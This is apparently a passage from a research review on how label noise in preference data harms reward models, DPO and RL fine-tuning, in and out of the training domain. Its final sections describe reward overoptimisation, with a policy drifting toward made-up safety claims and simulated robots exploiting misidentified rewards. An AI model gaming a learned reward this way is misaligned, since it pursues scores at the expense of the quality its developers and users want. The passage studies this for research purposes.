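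The team ran two such experiments, both with images. Models trained on clean data are usually more accurate out of domain if they are more accurate in domain. The first experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label in training but much less so in the test. The researchers trained networks of various widths until they fitted every label. With little noise, the networks that did better in domain also did better out of domain, but with more noise they did worse out of domain.

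The second experiment used satellite photographs of five kinds of site, and 90% of the training images followed a fixed pairing between region and kind of site. The researchers gave each label a 50% chance of being wrong (with five classes, the right label can still be the most common one), fine-tuned about 400 pretrained networks, and tested them on photographs from a later period. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy were negatively correlated among networks that had fitted all the noisy labels. The correlation was positive among networks that had fitted clean labels, and more weakly positive among those that had not fitted all the noisy ones. It was close to zero when the labels were noisy but region and site were not paired. In this dataset, the negative correlation appeared only when noise, complete fitting and a spurious feature were all present.

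A developer who picks the model with the best in-domain score would pick badly in that situation. But the correlation is across models that all learned from the same noisy labels, so it doesn't measure how much additional harm the noise does under shift. The 50% noise rate is also higher than nearly all estimates for preference data.

### How noise favours shortcuts

A model is more likely to rely on spurious features when labels are noisy. Qiao and Low show this by counting the examples the model would have to memorise. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, a true feature always gives the correct label, and a shortcut gives it 90% of the time.

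| Random flips | Left to memorise with the true feature | Left to memorise with the shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 260 | 60 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

The true feature's advantage shrinks by the same factor as before, 1 − 2ε. This matters because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example adds to them. If the true feature is also harder to represent, the model may settle for the shortcut. In Qiao and Low's theorem the shortcut solution has the smaller weights when

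‖w_true‖² − ‖w_shortcut‖² ≥ n(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ε)C

The left side is the extra weight that the true feature needs, n is the number of examples, ρ is the share that the shortcut gets right, and C is the average weight needed to memorise one example. Noise lowers the right side, so the shortcut can win even when the true feature needs less extra weight. More data raises the right side. The theorem compares two pure solutions, but a real model would probably mix them.

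One simulation used 1,000 examples, 3,000 nuisance features and a shortcut that worked for 99% of the examples. A classifier trained on clean labels did almost perfectly, even on the minority for which the shortcut failed. Adding label noise raised the error on that minority far more than on the majority. When the minority dominates in use, noise therefore raises error more than it does in the training domain.

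In Qiao and Low's test, more data reduced both errors, contrary to what Sanyal and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the two studies use different kinds of shift. Qiao and Low change only the balance between groups, and the nuisance features behave as they did in training. Sanyal and colleagues shift the nuisance features themselves, so every additional memorised label does harm.

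Qiao and Low also tested real photographs with 10% label noise. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut to the type of bird, the noise reduced ordinary training's accuracy on the worst-served group from 86.7% to 61.4%. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut to hair colour, it fell from 88.1% to 63.1%. These losses are large, but they describe only the worst group, and without the matching in-domain losses we can't tell how much more accuracy is lost outside the training domain than inside it.

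Methods designed to make models ignore shortcuts withstood noise better on coloured digits but had no consistent advantage on real photographs. Qiao and Low suggest three reasons. Pretrained models need fewer training steps, so they memorise less. A real shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the true feature. Gender, for example, may be harder for a model to recognise than blond hair. Finally, some of these methods find shortcuts by comparing groups of training data in which the shortcut works more or less often, and the groups of photographs may have differed too little.

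### Accuracy lost in and out of domain

Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, report all four accuracies needed to calculate the extra accuracy lost outside the training domain, for two image datasets. OfficeHome shows everyday objects in several visual styles, and TerraIncognita has pictures from wildlife cameras. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others, using asymmetric noise, which flips labels to particular wrong classes. SAGM and ERM++ are training methods designed to help models generalise to new domains. Each loss below is the clean accuracy minus the noisy accuracy, with the loss as a share of clean accuracy in brackets.

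| Dataset and method | Noise rate | Points lost in domain | Points lost out of domain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, SAGM | 20% | 6.7 (8.0%) | 5.1 (7.4%) | −1.6 |
| OfficeHome, SAGM | 40% | 21.4 (25.7%) | 17.1 (24.7%) | −4.3 |
| OfficeHome, ERM++ | 20% | 6.6 (7.8%) | 5.9 (8.2%) | −0.7 |
| OfficeHome, ERM++ | 40% | 22.0 (25.9%) | 19.4 (27.1%) | −2.6 |
| TerraIncognita, SAGM | 20% | 8.5 (9.8%) | 10.9 (21.2%) | +2.4 |
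| TerraIncognita, SAGM | 40% | 30.3 (34.9%) | 20.4 (39.8%) | −9.9 |
| TerraIncognita, ERM++ | 20% | 10.0 (11.6%) | 2.5 (5.3%) | −7.5 |
| TerraIncognita, ERM++ | 40% | 29.8 (34.7%) | 16.9 (35.6%) | −12.9 |

In seven of the eight rows, noise lowered accuracy by fewer points out of domain than in domain. As a share of clean accuracy, however, the out-of-domain loss was larger in five rows. Many of the differences are small, and the two TerraIncognita results at 20% noise conflict. The table doesn't support a large, regular extra loss out of domain. It also doesn't contradict Sanyal and colleagues, whose mechanism applies only when models fit every wrong label and shifts oppose the nuisance weights.

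The same paper reports that domain shift also makes wrong labels harder to detect. Many cleaning methods treat examples that are hard for a model to fit as probably mislabelled, but correctly labelled examples from an unfamiliar domain are hard to fit too. On one dataset drawn from four sources, the existing method UNICON kept mostly images from one source as clean and flagged most images from another as noise. Wang, Liu and Plummer instead compare each suspect image with typical images of every class from other domains, where a misleading background or colour is less likely to recur. On rotated digits with 30% of labels flipped between similar-looking digits, this raised the share of correct training labels from 76% to 98%, and out-of-domain accuracy from 87.9% to 97.8%.

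Noise from an earlier stage of training can have a clearer effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pretrained image models with 0 to 30% of the labels or captions wrong. They then froze each model's features and trained only a linear classifier on top for a series of new tasks. When a new task's training and test images came from the same distribution, average accuracy was slightly higher with 5 or 10% pretraining noise than with none. When the distributions differed, for instance when a classifier trained on photographs was tested on sketches, accuracy was already lower at 5% noise and kept falling as noise increased.

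Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based on the singular values of a model's features, which measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. For example, a model trained on clean labels might have singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and one trained on noisy labels 4, 2, 2 and 2. The noisy model's features vary more evenly across directions, which can help to separate the classes of a familiar task. But its largest singular value makes up only 40% of the total, compared with 60% for the clean model, and the researchers found that a smaller share went along with worse results out of domain. This correlation doesn't prove that the more even spread causes the worse results.

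A follow-up, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (2024), reports the same split between in-domain and out-of-domain results across data sizes, noise types, model designs and tuning methods. Both papers study wrong labels in pretraining. In language model alignment, the wrong labels appear during fine-tuning, after the model has formed most of its features from ordinary text.

### How much language models memorise

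The mechanism that Sanyal and colleagues describe is strongest when a model fits all its wrong labels. Developers often fine-tune language models for only one or a few epochs, which may be too few for the model to fit them all.

Pretrained language models seem slow to memorise errors. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) tracked BERT, an early language model from Google, as it learned to label words from data with up to 50% noise. BERT first learned the general pattern, then went through a long phase in which it predicted the correct labels even for mislabelled examples. It memorised the errors only after that, in steps that coincided with repeated passes over the same examples. Two related models were also robust to noise during the middle phase, but a pretrained image network began to memorise noisy examples immediately. The image experiments above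 may therefore overstate how much a briefly fine-tuned language model memorises.

Memorised errors may also do less damage than the linear theory implies. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong sums. By step 4,000 it produced the correct first digit for almost all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen their correct sums. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them but still solved new problems almost perfectly.

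The trained network still computed the correct answer to mislabelled problems, then overrode it with the memorised one in later layers. Predictions read from an intermediate layer matched the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about a tenth of the time. At the last layer, they nearly always matched the memorised digit. In a second task, about chains of relationships between people, removing the intermediate person from the network's internal state made it worse at recalling memorised answers too.

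Du and colleagues cite work finding that small changes to the input disrupt memorised answers, and they suggest that the network then produces the correct result. If so, a memorised error would affect only its own example and do little harm in a new domain, where that example never appears. But they trained small networks from scratch with little noise and tested them on new problems of the same kind, so the suggestion remains untested outside the training domain. They also expect generalisation to collapse at high enough noise rates.

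The fine-tuning method may also limit memorisation. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, whose size is set by its rank. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that a correction of rank r to a d × k matrix cannot memorise every possible assignment of labels once the number of examples exceeds the order of r(d + k − r). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, r(d + k − r) is about 65,000.

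The limit is looser than it sounds, because developers usually apply LoRA to dozens of matrices at once, which raises the total capacity. A model that can't memorise every possible labelling may also still memorise the particular errors in its data. Steele also argues that LoRA learns clean patterns before noise, which matches the results for BERT.

Training for a single epoch doesn't fully prevent overfitting either. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within one epoch. They avoided this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together.

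Wrong labels can also do extra harm outside the training domain without memorisation. This can happen in a linear model with one signal feature and k nuisance features, all equal to +1 or −1, after a single small training step on n examples. Each weight moves in proportion to the sum of feature times label over the examples. For the signal feature, each correct label adds 1 to the sum and each flipped label subtracts 1, so the sum is n(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. A nuisance feature is unrelated to the label, flipped or not, so its sum is random, with typical size √n at any noise rate. Noise therefore shrinks the signal weight but not the typical size of the nuisance weights.

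On a fresh example, the nuisance features together add a random error of typical size √(kn). For large k, accuracy is about Φ(√(n/k) · (1 − 2ε)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the nuisance features are twice as large in the new domain, which halves the number inside Φ. The table shows accuracy with clean labels and then with 20% noise.

| Examples per nuisance feature | In domain | Out of domain | Extra cost |
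|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.9% → 96.4% | 93.3% → 81.6% | +8.3 points |
| 1 | 84.1% → 72.6% | 69.1% → 61.8% | −4.2 points |

The mechanism and the shift are the same in both rows, but the extra loss out of domain, in accuracy points, changes sign. With plenty of data, the model has a large enough margin in domain that noise barely lowers accuracy, and the shift uses up that margin. With little data, the model is already close to chance out of domain and has fewer points to lose, which may also partly explain the negative values on TerraIncognita. As a share of above-chance accuracy, the loss from noise is larger out of domain in both rows, at 27% against 7% in domain with plenty of data and 38% against 34% with little.

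## Experiments that flip preference labels

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a human preference dataset are wrong, so researchers usually measure how much wrong labels harm a model by adding errors themselves. They treat a set of labels as correct, flip a chosen share of them, and train one model on the altered labels and another on the originals.

### A simulated annotator

Gao and colleagues ran an early and thorough experiment of this kind in 2024. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on people's preferences and used its scores to define what counts as a good answer. A 770-million-parameter model learned from the labels. Both were versions of T5, a family of Google language models that was several years old by then.

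The small model first learned two tasks by supervised fine-tuning: summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. It then generated eight answers to every training prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four random pairs. The large model labelled the pairs, with errors at a chosen rate, and the researchers used DPO to train the small model on those labels.

The errors were the three kinds described in the opening section: flips at a constant rate, flips that become more likely as the two scores get closer, and flips caused by adding a random error to each score. Gao and colleagues adjusted each kind to produce the same noise rates, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points. They measured success by the win rate, the share of held-out prompts on which the large model scored the trained model's answer above its answer before DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

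Adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Theory predicts this steepening, because the right answer's lead in the labels shrinks towards zero as the noise rate nears one half. Training still helped at 45% noise. At 50%, where the labels are random, the win rate fell below one half, which means DPO made the model worse. DPO changes the model whatever the labels are, and a random change probably harms a trained model more often than it improves one.

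At equal rates, the three types of noise did about the same harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters and the type does not, but their three types are similar. In each, the better answer keeps a majority of the votes, and none systematically favours long or flattering answers.

The researchers also tried to limit the damage, in part by regularising more strongly so that the model would have less freedom to fit wrong labels. In separate tests, they raised β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A higher β generally didn't help, and for some kinds of noise it lowered the win rate on the summaries. More dropout did significant harm.

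Filtering worked better. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs where σ of the gap between the two answers' scores exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 requires a gap of at least 1.39. On the summaries, 20% noise concentrated on close pairs corresponds to γ = 0.9 in the earlier formula, which gives a pair at the threshold an 18% chance of a wrong label. The chance was lower for the pairs they kept and higher, up to 50%, for those they discarded. The filter removed more than half the data and still improved results at every noise rate, on both tasks, for both kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs. It did not help against flips at a constant rate, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. At a threshold of 0.99, so little data remained that results got worse everywhere.

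Developers couldn't copy this filter exactly, because it measured closeness with the same scores that defined the correct labels. Anyone who had those scores could correct the labels directly. The large model also both annotated the data and judged the final test, so a flaw in its judgments would count as quality in the results. The test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, so the experiment measures only the in-domain harm of noise.

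### Newer tests in the training domain

Later researchers have repeated the basic experiment on models about ten times as large, usually by flipping the labels of a published dataset. Such labels contain errors already. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way of correcting labels during DPO, compared UltraFeedback's labels with the verdicts of a separate reward model. The two disagreed on 22.9% of the pairs, none of which the researchers had tampered with. If every disagreement were a label error, flipping another 20% at random would bring the noise rate to

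0.229 × 0.8 + 0.771 × 0.2 = 33.7%

If 22.9% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate to about 34%, not 42.9%, because some flips correct wrong labels. An experiment described as comparing 0% and 20% noise may therefore be comparing 23% and 34%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by relabelling every pair themselves.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how much of its best in-domain accuracy each model kept.

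| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely tolerant of noise, but their measure overstates this tolerance because random guessing also keeps a large share of accuracy. If a reward model trained on clean labels ranked 70% of pairs correctly, guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy. The 78.9% that Llama 2 kept on HH-RLHF would then mean an accuracy of 55%, and noise would have removed three quarters of the model's gain over chance. The figures above 90% do reflect modest losses. The results also give no sign that the larger models were more robust, since the plain 7-billion-parameter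 Llama 2 lost the most on three of the four datasets.

Accuracy can stay high despite flipped labels because it depends only on which answer scores higher. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels even improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, reducing the average mismatch from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels must therefore have been overconfident.

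Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same loss of confidence, measured by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. He flipped 0 to 50% of the HH-RLHF labels and trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30%. But its average score gap had already halved at a flip rate of 16.3%, while Gemma-2's halved at 32.6%.

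The Bradley-Terry formula roughly predicts how flipped labels shrink the score gap. If 80% of annotators prefer an answer, the ideal gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Flipping 22% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 67% and halves the gap. Halving it takes only 15% flips when 95% of annotators agree, and 25% when they are almost evenly split. DeBERTa's result is within that range, while Gemma-2 kept its gap at higher flip rates than the formula predicts. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of this change, which matters because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, as the next section explains.

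Newer results for DPO look less reassuring. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on features of the example, including some based on length. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy fell sharply on both datasets for every existing method in the comparison. It fell fastest for DPO and a related loss, SimPO, and more slowly for losses designed to tolerate noise (compared in a later section).

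### Flipped labels and unfamiliar benchmarks

Several of these researchers also tested their models on other data. Shen and colleagues used RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, and found much the same tolerance with up to 30 or 40% of labels flipped. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the fullest figures by noise level in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate how much better one answer is than the other on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Their reward model learns the boundaries between the levels along with the scores.

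To create noise, they replaced a share of the labels with a level drawn at random. Three of the seven levels point the right way, three point the wrong way and one is a tie, so replacing half the labels reverses only 21% of the preferences. The second column below gives the percentage reversed among labels that expressed a preference, and the other columns give accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
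|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

Replacing half the labels lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on Safety, 9.2 on Chat Hard and 18.5 on Reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal, which can still be learned with more noise. This fits the theory, since a wide margin can shrink a lot before the model's rankings change. When they replaced three quarters of the labels, however, accuracy on Safety fell by 15 points.

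The Reasoning results are harder to believe. Accuracy recovered as replacement rose from 50% to 75%, and a model trained only on random labels still scored 66.8%. It can't have learned good reasoning from such labels. More likely, its scores followed some property of the text, such as length or layout, that happened to match the right answers. Similarly, when Wu flipped half the labels, the reward model's scores largely followed length rather than becoming random, and their correlation with length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Noise can therefore leave a model relying on a spurious feature, and its accuracy on a new benchmark then depends on whether that feature helps or hurts there.

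Results on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, support the same conclusion. In its Hard pairs, the rejected answer is longer and better formatted than the preferred one. With every label random, Afsharrad and colleagues' model ranked 37% of the Hard pairs correctly and 54% of the Easy ones. Accuracy on code fell only from 51.5% to 50.0% when the researchers replaced half the labels, but the model trained on clean labels was already hardly better than guessing, which can hide the effect of noise.

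Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level, which seemed to have almost no effect on their reward model. Even when they moved every label, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, slightly above the clean model's. They attribute this to the learned boundaries absorbing the annotators' systematic errors. However, each label had an equal chance of moving up or down, so there was no consistent bias to absorb. A one-level move also can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B, only change its strength or create or break a tie. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of labels that pick the wrong response.

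The noisy models were also tested on fresh HelpSteer2 data, but that test measured how well they predicted the level of preference. RewardBench measures only whether they pick the better answer, so the in-domain and out-of-domain drops in performance aren't comparable, and it remains unknown how much more harm noise does under distribution shift.

### The extra cost at a 25% flip rate

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) report all four accuracies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a mixed collection of preference data, with the original labels and with 25% of them flipped. They tested the models in domain on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection, and out of domain on MT-Bench, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpful, honest and harmless answers.

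They compared a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with their own design. A standard reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of a few thousand internal features, with weights that can be positive or negative. Duan and colleagues replace these features with 1,024 factors. Each answer activates factor k to a degree θₖ, and each factor has one weight Φₖ that is the same for all answers, so that

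r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖΦₖ

Neither θₖ nor Φₖ can be negative, and the training penalises models that use many factors at once. To represent uncertainty about both, the model draws them from probability distributions during training (hence "Bayesian"). The design is meant to let a few meaningful factors determine most of the score, while accidental patterns, including those created by wrong labels, get weights near zero. One factor responded to curt refusals, such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" in reply to a question about blowing up a balloon. Some evidence suggests that the design reduces reliance on length. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the new one.

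Each cell in the table shows the accuracy (%) with the original labels, then with 25% of the labels flipped. The number in brackets is how many more percentage points of accuracy are lost to label noise under shift than without it.

| Reward model and training pairs | In domain | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, standard, 40,000 | 68.8 → 66.0 | 70.3 → 61.5 (+6.0) | 69.1 → 65.8 (+0.5) | 64.5 → 61.1 (+0.6) |
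| Gemma 2B, non-negative, 40,000 | 74.2 → 71.8 | 83.6 → 78.3 (+2.9) | 75.2 → 74.2 (−1.4) | 72.5 → 67.6 (+2.5) |
| Gemma 2B, standard, 400,000 | 72.1 → 69.5 | 73.4 → 73.3 (−2.5) | 71.2 → 70.5 (−1.9) | 68.2 → 67.3 (−1.7) |
| Gemma 2B, non-negative, 400,000 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 86.4 → 84.7 (−0.9) | 76.1 → 75.0 (−1.5) | 73.2 → 70.5 (+0.1) |
| Gemma-2 2B, standard, 40,000 | 74.5 → 71.2 | 84.2 → 82.4 (−1.5) | 73.3 → 72.2 (−2.2) | 75.7 → 67.5 (+4.9) |
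| Gemma-2 2B, non-negative, 40,000 | 77.2 → 74.6 | 87.8 → 86.9 (−1.7) | 76.8 → 74.8 (−0.6) | 79.7 → 80.6 (−3.5) |
| Gemma-2 2B, standard, 400,000 | 76.6 → 74.5 | 86.4 → 81.9 (+2.4) | 75.2 → 73.6 (−0.5) | 77.5 → 76.4 (−1.0) |
| Gemma-2 2B, non-negative, 400,000 | 78.8 → 77.4 | 88.2 → 85.9 (+0.9) | 78.2 → 77.2 (−0.4) | 79.5 → 79.5 (−1.4) |

The extra loss outside the training domain is positive in 9 of the 24 comparisons and negative in 15, and it averages −0.1 points. By benchmark, the average is +0.7 on HHH-Alignment, −1.0 on MT-Bench and +0.1 on RewardBench. Measuring each loss as a share of above-chance accuracy doesn't change the sign of any comparison, so floor effects don't explain the lack of a pattern. For these models and benchmarks, randomly flipping 25% of the preference labels did about as much damage outside the training domain as inside it.

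Some individual losses were much larger than that average. The standard Gemma 2B model trained on 40,000 pairs lost 8.8 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.8 in domain. With ten times the data, it lost 0.1 points on HHH-Alignment. The newer Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend on this benchmark, losing 1.8 points with the small dataset and 4.5 with the large one. This reversal looks more like chance than an effect of data size.

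Results for another reward model in the same study give an idea of how large the chance variation is. It used the method of Yang and colleagues, which trains a model to keep writing text while it learns to score. With Gemma 2B and 400,000 pairs, its in-domain accuracy was 73.2% with the original labels and 75.3% with a quarter of them flipped. Sampling error on 8,000 test pairs is too small to explain the rise, and random errors are unlikely to have taught the model anything, so some other difference between the training runs probably caused it. Most of the extra losses in the table are no larger than this 2.1-point difference.

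Small choices in training can have effects of similar size. On data with 20% of labels flipped, lengthening the warm-up phase of *PLC-DPO* from 7% to 30% of training raised its average over three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flips the same pairs for every method it compares, which removes one source of random variation. Repeating each run with several random seeds would do more to establish whether the extra drop in performance differs from zero.

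Errors in the test labels could also distort the comparison. The in-domain test pairs come from the same collection as the training data and presumably contain the same mistakes. If 20% of their labels were wrong at random, the measured in-domain losses would be 60% of the true ones, so a measured loss of 2.8 points would mean a true loss of 4.7. If the HHH-Alignment labels were clean, the largest extra loss in the table would then fall from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

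As the theory section explains, Sanyal and colleagues found that enlarging a noisy dataset can lower out-of-domain accuracy when a model fits every wrong label. When Duan and colleagues flipped 25% of labels, increasing the training set from 40,000 to 400,000 pairs raised the standard model's out-of-domain accuracy in five of six comparisons and lowered it by half a point in the sixth. They trained with LoRA for two epochs, which may have left their models too little opportunity to memorise the errors. Shen and colleagues found less benefit from more data. Larger training sets often didn't improve their models' RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them, but this test used the published labels and didn't vary noise and size together.

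The flips hurt the non-negative design somewhat less than the standard one. It lost an average of 2.3 points in domain and 1.8 out of domain, compared with 2.7 and 3.0 for the standard design. But most of its lead existed before any labels were flipped, and Duan and colleagues trained it at five times the baseline's learning rate, so the design may not explain all of the difference. In another test on 40,000 pairs, they raised the flip rate from 10 to 40%. At 40%, they report gains of up to 16.7% over the standard model, and results close to a standard model's with only 10 to 20% of labels flipped.

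All the rows in the table concern small reward models. For DPO, Gao and colleagues measured win rates only in the training domain, and *PLC-DPO* reports a benchmark average but no matching in-domain figure for clean and flipped labels. Neither result therefore shows how much more flipped labels reduce performance outside the training domain than inside it.

### What random flips leave out about human error

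Random errors cancel over many similar pairs, but people's errors often follow a rule that a model can learn. A model that has learned to prefer long, friendly answers will also apply that preference to tax questions. Experiments with random flips cannot measure this effect, because random flips do not favor any kind of answer. These experiments also do not test what happens when the error rate differs between subjects, because a simulated annotator with a 20% flip rate is as reliable on contract law as on cleaning products.

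Wu tried to imitate human error more closely by choosing which labels to flip. He flipped the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest score gaps in one condition and the 30% with the largest in another. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both of his models. DeBERTa's preference changed on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when he flipped half of all labels at random (44%). Flipping the clear pairs changed its preference on 23% and left most of the signal intact. If people mostly err on close pairs, experiments that flip labels at random would understate the damage.

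This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that noise concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than constant flips. The results may differ because most of their close pairs kept the right label, whereas Wu reversed all of his, which made the errors systematic. His result is still surprising, since Wang and colleagues improved a reward model by reversing the fifth of pairs with the lowest preference strength, and *RLTHF* improved DPO with a similar correction. Wu attributes his result to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. The result is weak evidence about how much human error matters until someone repeats the test with another measure of closeness.

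His study of real people is more convincing. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a second page. In four trials per participant, that page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified an answer they had rejected. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

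Wu made these swaps himself, so 91% is not an estimate of how often labels are wrong. But it suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices would catch few misclicks. An annotator who clicked on the wrong answer might well defend it, and the written reason would make the wrong label look more trustworthy.

Some errors don't come from annotators. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of examples. Based on random-flip experiments, we would expect a model trained with that many wrong labels to learn almost nothing. But a bug applies the same wrong rule every time, and a model can learn that rule well.

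A more realistic experiment would have rushed crowd workers and careful experts label the same pairs of answers. Researchers could then train one model on each set of labels and test both models inside and outside the training domain. The difference between the two losses would include the effects of any habits the crowd workers share.

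## Reinforcement learning on noisy rewards

In the experiments with flipped labels, researchers tested each reward model on answers collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes the answers itself, so a scoring error that affects one answer in a hundred on a benchmark can affect most of what the model produces.

### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

Suppose a model writes a batch of answers to the bleach question. Most resemble the answers that annotators compared, and the reward model scores these fairly accurately. By chance, a few contain something rare in the labelled data, such as a claim that professional cleaners recommend the mixture. So few labels cover such answers that one or two wrong labels can largely determine their scores, and the reward model rates some much too high and others much too low.

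On a benchmark, these errors would partly cancel, but reinforcement learning makes overrated answers more probable and underrated ones less probable, so the remaining errors are mostly overratings. In the next batch, more answers mention professional cleaners, and some add a made-up safety certificate. No annotator has compared answers like these, so the scores become less reliable as training goes on.

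An invented example shows how fast this can happen. As the opening section explained, the best solution to the usual objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose that 99% of the starting model's answers are familiar. Their true quality is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are unfamiliar and on average 4 points worse. The reward model's scores don't reflect this difference, and its errors on these answers have a standard deviation of 2.

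| Penalty β | Share of unfamiliar answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.0 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 6% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 9.6 | −1.8 |

With β at 1, training improves true quality. With β at 0.5, the score keeps rising while true quality falls below its starting point, which researchers call overoptimisation. Cleaner labels would make a large difference at β = 0.5. If they reduced the standard deviation of the errors on unfamiliar answers from 2 to 1.5, 36% of answers would be unfamiliar and average quality would be about 0.6. An in-domain test would hardly detect the improvement, because only 1% of its answers would be unfamiliar.

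Wu found that label noise also shrinks the gaps between scores. Since only the ratio r/β matters, halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, and the trained model stays closer to its starting point. This is fairly harmless in itself, but a developer who sees little progress may lower β or scale up the scores, which magnifies the errors along with the signal. In the linear model from the theory section, noise shrank only the signal weight, so rescaling would give the nuisance features more influence than they had under clean labels.

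### Noisy preferences in simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured both sides of this process on simulated robots. Researchers can write a simulated robot's true reward as a formula, which is rarely possible for a chatbot. The robot has to touch a target with its arm in Reacher, bring a spoon to a person's mouth in Feeding, and scratch a spot on a person's arm in Itch Scratching.

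The researchers recorded robots of varying competence, used the true reward to label pairs of recordings, and trained a small reward network on the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then used reinforcement learning to find a policy (the robot's rule for choosing its movements) that scored highly on the learned reward. For the first results, each reward network was trained on 52,326 pairs, all labelled correctly.

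| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the policy search had not failed. In the Feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network could learn to reward movement towards the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth. Both rewards favor the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the robot earned more by moving the spoon past the person's face. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because speed was weakly correlated with reward in the recordings, and spinning was far faster than any movement in them.

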